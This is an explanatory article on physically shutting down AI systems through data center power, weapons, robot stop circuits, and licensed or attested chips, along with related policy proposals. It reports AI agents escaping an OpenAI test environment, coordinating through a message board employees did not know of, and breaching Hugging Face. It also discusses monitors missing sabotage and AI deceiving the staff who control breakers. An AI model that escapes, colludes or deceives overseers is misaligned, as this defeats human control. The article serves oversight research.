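# Physical shutdown of AI in data centers, edge devices and robot fleets

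## What would have to be stopped, and the physical ways of stopping it

Physical shutdown of artificial intelligence (AI) means stopping an AI system by acting on the machines that run it. A utility could cut the electricity to a data center, an army could destroy the electronics inside, a manufacturer could build chips that stop working without valid permission, and a factory worker could press the stop button on a robot. Companies ordinarily stop AI with software, by ending a program or withdrawing the credentials it needs to act. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product for this called "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, it can halt a single request, one AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) or a whole company account. Physical measures are a fallback for a loss of control, when an AI system acts in ways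 its developers and users did not intend and cannot stop by ordinary means.

In 2026, OpenAI overhauled its response system after some of its agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, staff who receive an alarm must now pause the agents' activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. This pause is carried out in software and works on machines that OpenAI can command, but it does not stop a copy of an AI running elsewhere.

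### Why copies are the difficulty

A desktop computer is easy to switch off because it stands in one place and gets its power through one cable. Cutting the power stops everything the computer is doing.

The core of an AI model is its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds. The weights are stored in a file. To start a running copy of the model, a computer loads this file into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. Cutting the power ends the running copy but leaves the file on the disk, so anyone who restores the power can start the model again. It also doesn't affect copies on other machines. Large models are even harder to shut down because a single running copy may be spread across many computers, and Axios writes that "there's no single plug to pull."

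These files are small enough to move easily. The weights of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, take up 594 gigabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison. They fit on one ordinary disk drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer them in about 80 minutes. Shutting down a widely copied AI therefore means stopping every running copy. A lasting shutdown also requires securing or erasing every stored file, because one overlooked copy on a suitable machine is enough to restart the AI.

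Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, make the same distinction in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They judge shutdown "relatively technically straightforward" while an AI remains inside data centers. Once it has spread widely to personal computers and similar devices, they are unsure that anyone could shut it down. The first difficulty is finding it. In the hopeful case, investigators might trace a rogue system through its internet addresses to a few sites. In the bad case, many copies run on consumer hardware or on a botnet, a network of computers hijacked without their owners' knowledge. These judgments are untested, but they identify the factor to look at, which is how much AI runs in places that people can find.

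### Where AI runs in 2026

A great deal of it runs in very large buildings. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware through satellite images and permits, lists 96 AI data centers with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts for computing equipment, or 19.6 gigawatts once cooling and other overhead come in. New York City's demand peaks at 11 gigawatts. The largest site by power, an Amazon data center for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts. The largest by computing is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator that analysts use as a common unit for comparing chips.)

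Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that this list captures 46% of the world's deployed AI computing as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Switching off every site on the list might therefore leave anywhere from 21% to 70% of that computing running. The most likely omissions are data centers below 100 megawatts, which get less news coverage and could together add up to a significant amount.

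Ownership is easier to establish. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers. The people who could open the circuit breaker therefore often work for a different company from the people who built the model. The explorer's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI roughly estimates that 16 million are in operation worldwide. If both figures are about right, stopping all five developers would have left around three fifths of the world's AI computing switched on, and much of it could in principle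 host a copy of somebody's model.

The computing that would have to be stopped is spread across several countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data that put the United States' share of the computing performance in large clusters of AI chips at about three quarters and China's at about 15%. It also cites a count of 30 countries with public cloud data centers that offer AI chips.

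The strongest American models run only on hardware that their developers own, rent or license, because the developers keep the weights private. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt them, though the biggest models still need a lot of hardware. Willison (2026) reported in July that Moonshot had announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The previous record holder among open models, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion. Moonshot said it would publish K3's weights within days, which would let other organizations host and modify the model themselves, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, adds that running it at scale "still needs serious hardware". At four bits per parameter, the compression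 that Moonshot used for K2 Thinking, K3's weights would occupy about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them just to hold one copy of the weights, and running the model would take more memory. Universities and mid-sized companies have equipment on that scale, but most households do not.

Open models also lag closed ones by only about four months, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). If that holds, a model of similar ability would be available for download within a few months of a shutdown aimed at the owner of a dangerous closed model, unless something also held back the open releases.

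Smaller models already run on edge devices, which are computers outside data centers, such as phones, PCs, cars and cameras. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model on the phone, without a signal. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, Gomes reports, and free tools let people run compressed versions on consumer hardware, where cloud companies can't monitor them. Manufacturers sold hundreds of millions of PCs and smartphones with AI-accelerating chips in 2025, according to the consultancy Deloitte. But Mainelli and Ma (2026) conclude in *Agents at the Edge*, a presentation for the market researcher IDC, that the first wave of such devices moved little AI work out of the cloud, partly because cloud AI remained far better.

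For shutdown, though, how people use their hardware now matters less than what it could run. A phone cannot hold Kimi K3, which limits how far the strongest models could spread today, but that limit is easing. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Part of that drop came from smaller models matching larger ones, and the same trend would eventually let desktop computers run models as capable as those that now need servers.

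### Robots

A robot fleet is a group of robots, vehicles or drones that share software and a command link. Most robots in service are factory machines. According to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, 5 million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China.

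Mobile machines are fewer, but their numbers are growing faster. Another IFR release, published by LiveNews.co.nz as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), reports sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Nearly half of them move goods around warehouses and other workplaces. Sales of full-size humanoids came to about 7,000, and the federation notes that many of their applications still need teleoperation, with a person steering the robot from a distance. Robotaxis and drones are not included in the count of factory robots, but they matter greatly for shutdown because they move among the public and do much of their work far from their operators.

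For shutdown, it is more useful to know where each robot's control software runs, which these totals do not show. A typical industrial arm takes its commands from a controller in a cabinet beside it. A robotaxi carries its driving computer on board because a car in traffic cannot wait for a reply from a distant server, although remote staff may help when it gets stuck. Other robots send camera images to a model in a data center and receive instructions back. Turning off the data center would leave these robots without instructions, while the arm and the car could continue with the software they already have. The trend seems to be toward on-board control. PYMNTS's *Edge AI Is Gaining on the Cloud*, a trade-press report from the CES electronics show, expects training to stay in large data centers while robotics and other interactive uses increasingly run locally. It gives no figures, so the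 pace is unclear.

### Four places to act

One way to stop AI hardware is to cut its electricity. Staff can open breakers inside a building, a utility can disconnect the substation that feeds it, or a grid operator can order the customer to cut its use of grid power (a curtailment). Data centers keep batteries and generators for such interruptions, so a site that loses grid power may keep running. Laptops and nearly all mobile robots also have batteries.

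Electronics could also be disabled directly. Bombs do this one building at a time. High-power microwave weapons, which are non-nuclear, disrupt electronics at short range with a beam of radio energy. A nuclear explosion far above the ground produces a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electric field that can reach equipment across a wide region. Barnett and colleagues list electromagnetic weapons, partial shutdowns of the electrical grid and very large-scale cyberattacks among the last resorts that researchers might study for stopping an AI that has left the data centers. They do not argue that any of these would succeed.

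Another method builds the control into the chip. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed accelerators that slow down or stop without a current operating license, a signed permission that expires. A related tool, remote attestation, is a signed report from a chip that lets a distant party check which hardware and software are running. Axios reports that versions of the licensing technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. It also says that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that every advanced chip carried the mechanism.

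Robots can also be stopped through their own stop circuits. An emergency stop halts dangerous motion by removing power, either at once or after a controlled halt. On a well-designed machine, it works regardless of what the planning software is doing. It should leave the machine in a safe state, in which it endangers nobody. Cutting power does not always achieve this, since a drone that loses power in the air falls on whatever is below.

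Disconnecting the network contains an AI without stopping it. A model on an isolated server goes on computing, but it can no longer send its weights elsewhere, break into other machines or buy anything. As a milder way to slow a rogue system's spread, Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at the cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms from which it might obtain resources. Disconnection halts a robot that depends on a data center for every move, but a self-contained robot may keep driving. Disconnection can also block an order to stop, because that order would often arrive over the same cable that carries a rogue AI's instructions out.

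### Sending a stop signal, or withholding approval

An off switch, meaning any prepared way of stopping AI hardware, can work in two ways. The machine can run until it receives a stop signal, or it can have a dead-man's switch, which stops it unless it keeps receiving approval to run. Railways have long used dead-man's switches that brake the train if the driver collapses and releases a handle or pedal.

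A stop signal works only if somebody notices the problem, identifies the machines involved and gets the signal to each one, and each machine then stops. Any of these steps can fail, including the first. In Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring for sabotage, summarized by Axios, the monitors missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten. Physical methods, such as opening a breaker, avoid the network, but a crew still has to know where the building is.

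If a machine needs regular approval to keep running, withholding that approval stops it without anyone having to find it. For example, a chip might have an operating license that lasts 30 days. The licensing body signs each permission, and the chip checks the signature and expiry date. If no new permission has arrived when the old one runs out, the chip stops. A chip that a smuggler hides in a cellar with no internet connection would therefore stop when its license expired. Similarly, a drone built to land when it loses its operator's signal will do so even beyond radio range. The licensing body still needs a reason to refuse renewal, so monitoring remains necessary.

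If licenses last 30 days and renewals fall evenly across the month, half of the chips stop within 15 days of a decision to refuse renewal and the last of them on day 30, which is far too slow for an emergency that unfolds in hours. A one-hour license would be quick enough, but then any outage at the licensing body longer than an hour would halt chips that nobody meant to stop. The scheme also covers only hardware built for it. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and a scheme that began with new chips would leave those running.

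Each option should be judged on its effectiveness, collateral damage and failure mode. Effectiveness is the share of running copies it stops, how quickly it stops them, and whether they stay stopped. Collateral damage is whatever else it shuts down. For example, a regional blackout that shuts down a data center also affects the hospitals and water pumps on the same lines. Failure mode is what happens when the mechanism breaks or the wrong people gain control of it. An off switch that relies on a stop signal leaves a dangerous machine running if the signal is lost, while one that requires approval to keep running stops a harmless machine if the approval is lost. Which error is worse depends on the machine, and a setting that suits a training cluster might be a poor choice for an ambulance.

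People who have written about this subject hold four views. The first is that the most dangerous AI depends on large data centers, and that governments and operators should prepare now to switch those sites off. The second is that every AI chip should contain an off switch, so that it can be shut down wherever it is. The third is that remote switches in hardware are a bad idea because hackers, hostile states or the owners' own governments could exploit them. The fourth and most pessimistic is that no physical option is reliable once AI has spread, so prevention is the only dependable course.

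## The case for switching AI off at the data center

Training the most capable AI models takes many thousands of accelerators, and serving them to millions of users takes more. That many machines need large buildings with substations, cooling plants and staff, and outsiders can find the biggest of them from satellite images and permits. The case for switching AI off at the data center rests on these large sites, each of which already has circuit breakers and somebody who can open them. That person doesn't need to know why a model has started to misbehave or have its cooperation, because even an AI that has learned to deceive its monitors stops computing when its chips lose power.

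The case for switching AI off at the data center holds only while dangerous AI stays in supervised buildings. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) therefore ask governments to prepare the means of a shutdown before anyone needs it. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe the world will have to halt frontier AI development, perhaps for decades, to avoid human extinction. They concede that the rest of the world does not yet agree. They argue that a government that thinks extinction far-fetched could still want the ability to halt development, because the same monitoring and controls would help against terrorism and against AI that destabilizes relations between states.

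### What MIRI's researchers would build

Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", by which they mean all the technology, law and institutions that a legitimate authority, such as the US government or the UN Security Council, would need to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. It would have levels, so that the authority could stop one kind of activity, or stop for a short time, without shutting down everything.

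The authority would have to know where the chips are, control what they do and keep dangerous models from spreading. In their 2025 paper on technical requirements, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of the tools for each task. "High" means that no technological hurdle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototypes exist. Some of their ratings follow.

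| Task | Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments from manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Find the chips | Inspect data centers periodically | High |
| Find the chips | Gather AI computing into declared data centers | Medium |
| Find the chips | Have chips report their own location | Low |
| Control their use | Monitor or restrict computing at the data center | High |
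| Control their use | Monitor or restrict it through features of the chip | Low |
| Control their use | Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |
| Limit the spread of models | Restrict the open release of dangerous models | High |
| Limit the spread of models | Secure model weights against theft | Medium |
| Limit the spread of models | Make models that run only on particular hardware | Low |

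Data center controls get better ratings. Inspectors could start checking buildings with existing tools, while controls inside chips or on home computers mostly haven't been invented yet. But the researchers call these assessments preliminary, and they cover only the technology. A high rating for restricting open releases means that a government would need no new equipment to do it. The rating doesn't cover whether Chinese companies would stop publishing their weights, which is probably a harder question.

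In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a low-tech method for finding the chips. Inspectors could start immediately if countries let them in. They would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would rather follow chips through their narrow supply chain than search for secret data centers, partly because several modest sites can increasingly train a model together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows further methods that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to inspect nuclear sites, such as cameras that reveal tampering and checks of a building's design for hidden rooms.

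The emergency shutdown itself is the least developed part. Barnett and Scher list questions to answer first, such as who gives the order and through what chain of command, whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow, and whether there is an independent second way to shut off a data center if the first fails. They suggest war games to work out the design, and joint exercises in which military and cyber agencies practice their response. They also want protection against misuse of the switch, for example by a hacker, by officials seizing power or by a misaligned AI that turns off its competitors. Their agenda contains about 400 research questions, and they admit that plans for an off switch "currently don't have a concrete goal."

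Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could shut down an AI once it has spread to personal computers, but they hope to leave such machines out of any monitoring regime. They say this could become impossible if sufficiently advanced models have already spread, or if better algorithms let people do dangerous work with very little computing. Governments might then have to limit sales of gaming chips and monitor some private hardware, which would be far more intrusive than inspecting a few hundred industrial buildings. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that if thousands of consumer devices could together carry out forbidden training, checks that focus on AI chips would lose their value.

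The strongest models still need server hardware, so switching them off at the data center remains plausible for now. But security against model theft and limits on open release would have to work before an emergency.

### Unplugging a site, or some of its servers

Scher and Thiergart consider emergency shutdown as a way for one country to show another that its chips are idle. The simplest option is to disconnect a whole data center from both its primary and its backup power. They rate this as highly feasible and estimate that it would take less than a year to develop. A foreign inspector might be able to confirm that the machines were off without entering the site, by measuring its power draw and knowing what generators it has. Thermal imaging might also help.

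The drawback is that shutting down a whole site also stops its other computing. A cloud data center may run a hospital's records or a shop's payments in the same halls as its AI chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise against housing important ordinary computing alongside them. This advice is easy to follow in a new building for AI training, but in an older cloud site it could mean moving customers out well before any emergency.

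Staff could instead unplug particular chips or servers and leave the rest running, so that other users, such as a hospital or a shop, keep their service. Cameras or inspectors could confirm the shutdown easily, because AI chips can't operate once they are removed from their racks, cooling and network equipment. If the AI servers use power or cooling differently enough from the others, outside measurements might be enough. In an emergency, however, staff would first have to know which servers the AI was using, and if they missed any, part of it would keep running.

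Even a precise shutdown is very disruptive if critical services depend on AI, so Scher and Thiergart prefer measures that let permitted work continue. One measure they favor is limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 accelerators, for example, would have fast internal links but only a slow connection to anything outside. It could still answer text questions, but it could not efficiently take part in a large training run. They estimate that network equipment could enforce such limits within one to two years, though advances in training over slow links might make them ineffective.

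This would slow the development of new models more than it would restrain an existing one. A group of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of memory, enough to hold seven copies of the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 at four bits per parameter. The low-bandwidth connection would slow the copying of those weights elsewhere, but a rogue model could keep running inside the group.

Scher and Thiergart rate unplugging a site highly, but they assume strong political will and an operator who agrees to pull the plug, and they worry mainly about cheating by a hostile government. They do not test whether staff would act in time during a loss of control. They also warn that their methods for checking what chips are doing probably would not withstand a superintelligent system that tried to subvert them. An unplugged chip is much harder to subvert than a monitoring program, but a system might keep its chips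 from being unplugged by deceiving the people responsible for the breaker.

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told a conference in September 2025 that most AI safety measures run in software and assume that someone can cut the power. He warned that this assumption might fail and wanted future AI infrastructure to have kill switches built into the hardware (Gülen, 2025).

### OpenAI's procedure after the Hugging Face breach

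The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the assumption that a company supervises the AI in its own data center. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities when agents got out of the test environment. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they broke into Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI staff later said the agents had worked together for months beforehand and left one another notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. The company had monitored only its "highest risk workloads." The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the model that escaped was not among them. OpenAI controlled the hardware throughout, but this was little use while nobody there knew of a reason to stop the model.

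OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. When it announced this in August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts) were still on hold. Forlini writes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. It did so partly because of the Hugging Face breach and partly because of Astra, an unreleased model that it had judged a critical cybersecurity risk under its own rules. The pause was partial, since customer-facing work continued, but it shows that a leading company can halt expensive training when its managers decide to.

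Under the new procedure, automated monitors check models' written reasoning and actions, and should alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so if everything works, a pause comes at most about an hour after detection. The procedure also sets in advance what happens when staff are unsure, which is useful because stopping a large run is expensive and they will probably be tempted to wait for more evidence.

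OpenAI told Axios that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, an hour would have been more than enough. Outsiders can't easily check this claim. In September OpenAI declined to give House Democrats its logs of the incident, and Representative Greg Casar called the refusal "deeply concerning" (The Next Web, 2026; Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says*). The monitors may also miss things. Forlini notes research, including work at Anthropic, in which models' written reasoning did not always reflect their actual motives. OpenAI says it designed its training to reduce that risk.

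For now, people make the final decision to pause. OpenAI says it aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, which would remove the half hour of human checking but also the person who might notice a false alarm. OpenAI would therefore presumably need a higher threshold for shutting down a public service that hospitals depend on than for stopping a training run.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

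A company's own procedure doesn't bind anyone else, and the company can change it. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives to make shutdown a legal duty. The bill would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It would cover a company only if the company offers such a system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

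Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would write the detailed rules within 90 days of enactment. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gentler steps such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

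The government could use its emergency power only after a "covered incident." The term includes cases in which an AI sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, conceals its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursues goals that its developer and operator did not intend. It also includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it. After consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, the homeland security secretary could determine that an incident had occurred and order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

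A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, and the company could also take the order to a federal appeals court. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The AI Kill Switch Act would be a modest off switch by MIRI's standards. It applies only under American law and to commercial services, and it lets the company choose the method, so a software command could satisfy it without cutting the power. The emergency power begins only after an incident. The reporting deadline is also slow compared with OpenAI's one-hour procedure. A company could comply and still leave the secretary uninformed for two weeks, although the secretary could act sooner on information from elsewhere. An order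 would also require the company to preserve the model's weights, so that investigators could study what went wrong and a mistaken shutdown could be reversed, but someone would have to guard the stored weights.

The bill may not cover the kind of event that prompted it. It excludes incidents that arise in "red-teaming or other structured testing," meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that OpenAI's breach began in an internal evaluation and involved a model the company had not released. The bill covers systems that companies offer to third parties. The government might argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company have left that environment. But the bill doesn't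 define "other structured testing," and this argument wouldn't solve the problem of the unreleased model. The bill is clearest about products that customers already use, although a new model's most dangerous behavior may well appear before release.

At the end of November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. He had made the same case in July, saying in an interview his office republished that closed models were already hacking other companies. By then Anthropic and Meta had reported incidents of their own. If the session ends without a vote, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

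### Switching off a rival's data centers

The United States could not use its own laws to shut down a dangerous AI project in a country that refused to cooperate. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), addresses that case. Hendrycks directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They call their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. The expectation of sabotage would deter each government from trying.

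Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage is easy enough that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the AI powers, whether or not anyone approves. To make this situation less likely to end in war, they recommend that states tell one another how they would escalate, build large data centers away from cities, and allow enough inspection to distinguish a threatening project from ordinary use of AI. Barnett and colleagues note that the plan also includes export controls on chips and protection of model weights, to keep both away from rogue groups.

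MIRI's researchers see the same advantage in concentrated data centers but doubt that threats of sabotage would be a stable arrangement. Barnett and Scher argue that it works only if each side can see clearly into the other's projects and disrupt them. They write that both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but that either could change. A laboratory would also have to be secure enough to keep its model from criminals yet open enough for a rival government to observe and sabotage it. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high under threats of sabotage and low under an agreed international halt. These ratings are their own judgments, and they favor the halt, though treaty inspections are plainly less provocative than sabotage.

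Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation object to the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They argue that mutual assured destruction deterred an attack by threatening retaliation, whereas MAIM would have a state strike first, at a project that has attacked nobody and in a country that might have nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warns that spies might miss a breakthrough that needed little hardware, or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and set off a conflict.

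Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never required perfect information or exact red lines, and that large AI projects, with their many employees and machines, give foreign intelligence services plenty of sources. This is a fair answer while training requires buildings that satellites can photograph. It is weaker against Arnold's case of a breakthrough on modest hardware, which may not need a conspicuous building. MAIM also depends on stopping a project before it succeeds. A state that has already trained its model and stored the weights elsewhere could lose a data center and still have the AI.

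## The case for an off switch inside every AI chip

A stored copy of a model still needs accelerators to run. People who want an off switch inside every AI chip would therefore make each accelerator, wherever it is, need regular permission to operate.

Controlling the buildings that house AI chips is simpler than putting an off switch in every chip, as Petrie (2025) concedes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, which presents a design for such a switch. But companies and governments have commercial and strategic reasons to put powerful chips in places with little oversight, where thieves and unauthorized users can get at them.

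Smugglers move chips too. Gomes cites a network, since broken up by the US Justice Department, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 accelerators between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. That is a few thousand chips at typical prices. Estimates of the whole trade are much larger and less certain. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, cites analysts who think that over a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. CSIS also reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to get more than two million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, so a switch that Nvidia built into its own products would not have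 affected those chips.

### From export controls to an off switch

The proposal came out of trade policy. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later the Commerce Department asked for technical ideas to help enforce the rules. Two think tanks published proposals in January 2024. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, and RAND published a report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues on what they called hardware-enabled governance mechanisms.

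The CNAS report described export controls as a blunt tool. To work, they have to cover many countries and customers, which costs American firms sales and risks alienating partner governments. If the government could still restrict a chip after its sale, it could aim its rules at particular users. The report also argued that much of the technology is already in everyday use. An iPhone blocks apps that Apple hasn't authorized, Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's PC to prevent cheating. A follow-up, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), was more explicit about the need. It said that exporters and Commerce Department officials had no reliable way to track chips after sale.

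Later authors took the idea beyond smuggling. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie described a version that needs only new firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's basic functions. A regulator could use it against smugglers, but could also withhold permission from many chips at once if a frontier AI system proved to have very dangerous abilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended chips that disable themselves after tampering, unauthorized relocation or the expiry of a license. They expected this to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but not to provide perfect security. Politicians have mostly taken up the milder parts of the idea, such as the location checks in the Chip Security Act, a Senate bill of May 2025.

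The controls would also cover fewer chips than "every AI chip" suggests. CNAS would put them mainly on data center accelerators, and perhaps limited ones on gaming chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Such a rule would exempt nearly all electronics, including the phones and PCs that run smaller models.

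### How a chip reports on itself

Remote attestation, a chip's signed report on its own hardware and software, relies on a pair of matching numbers called keys. The private key stays inside the chip, which uses it to sign messages. The manufacturer records the public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from that chip but can't forge one.

The H100 already has the parts an off switch needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), drawing on the RAND report, describes how Nvidia fuses keys into each chip during manufacture. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware has a valid signature before running it.

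The chip then computes a digital fingerprint of its software, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the code. The outside party sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns a report containing that number and the fingerprint, signed with the chip's private key. The outside party verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. Because the report includes the random number, the outside party knows it is not a copy of an earlier one.

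Attestation reports what a chip is running but does not stop it. A chip running forbidden software can report this accurately and keep working. The owner of a smuggled chip can also leave it disconnected, and an authority would notice the missing reports only if it had a register of chips and expected reports from this one.

An accurate report may also fail to show whether a chip is being used dangerously. The reports that O'Gara and colleagues describe would include how many hours a chip has been active and how much computing it has done, but the purpose of that computing is harder to establish. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of chips that search a computer system for security flaws. The calculations are the same whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. In a loss of control, the dangerous model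 might well be an approved one running on approved firmware, in which case its chips would pass the check.

### Checking where a chip is

The same signed replies can show roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number over the internet and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, to make sure that the right chip answered, and notes the time. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

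distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away, and usually much closer, since cables don't run straight and equipment adds delay. Repeating the measurement from several landmarks gives a circle around each one, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

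A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but a slow one proves very little because the owner can always add delay. For example, a chip that replies after 60 milliseconds could be next door or 6,000 kilometers away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators assume a chip is in a forbidden location unless its replies rule that out. This puts the burden of proof on the owner, who then has a reason to connect the chip properly.

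*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested the method and located an Nvidia B200 to within 44 kilometers. It placed an older V100, which was farther from the nearest good landmark, within 270 kilometers of its declared site. The tests identified each chip by quirks of its hardware instead of a secret key, but the timing works the same way with either. This is precise enough to tell Texas from Shanghai, but a crew sent to open a breaker would still need the data center's address.

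Ansari cites an estimate that such a network, with several dozen landmarks, would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that a rudimentary prototype already exists for the H100 and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a version that uses its own servers as landmarks.

Location checks, like other attestation, only provide information, but Petrie and colleagues describe how to use them to control chips. A chip could contact a landmark itself and switch to a restricted mode if it got no reply quickly enough. Whoever ran the landmarks could then shut down a particular chip by not replying to it. To limit that power, Petrie and colleagues suggest anonymous requests, or chips that accept landmarks belonging to several countries. Chips at a site cut off from the internet for security couldn't reach any landmark, so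 the site would need another arrangement.

### Operating licenses

The RAND researchers called their version of the operating license offline licensing because the chip can check a license without connecting to the regulator. O'Gara and colleagues explain that it has three parts: the license, a meter that records how much the chip has done, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the license runs out.

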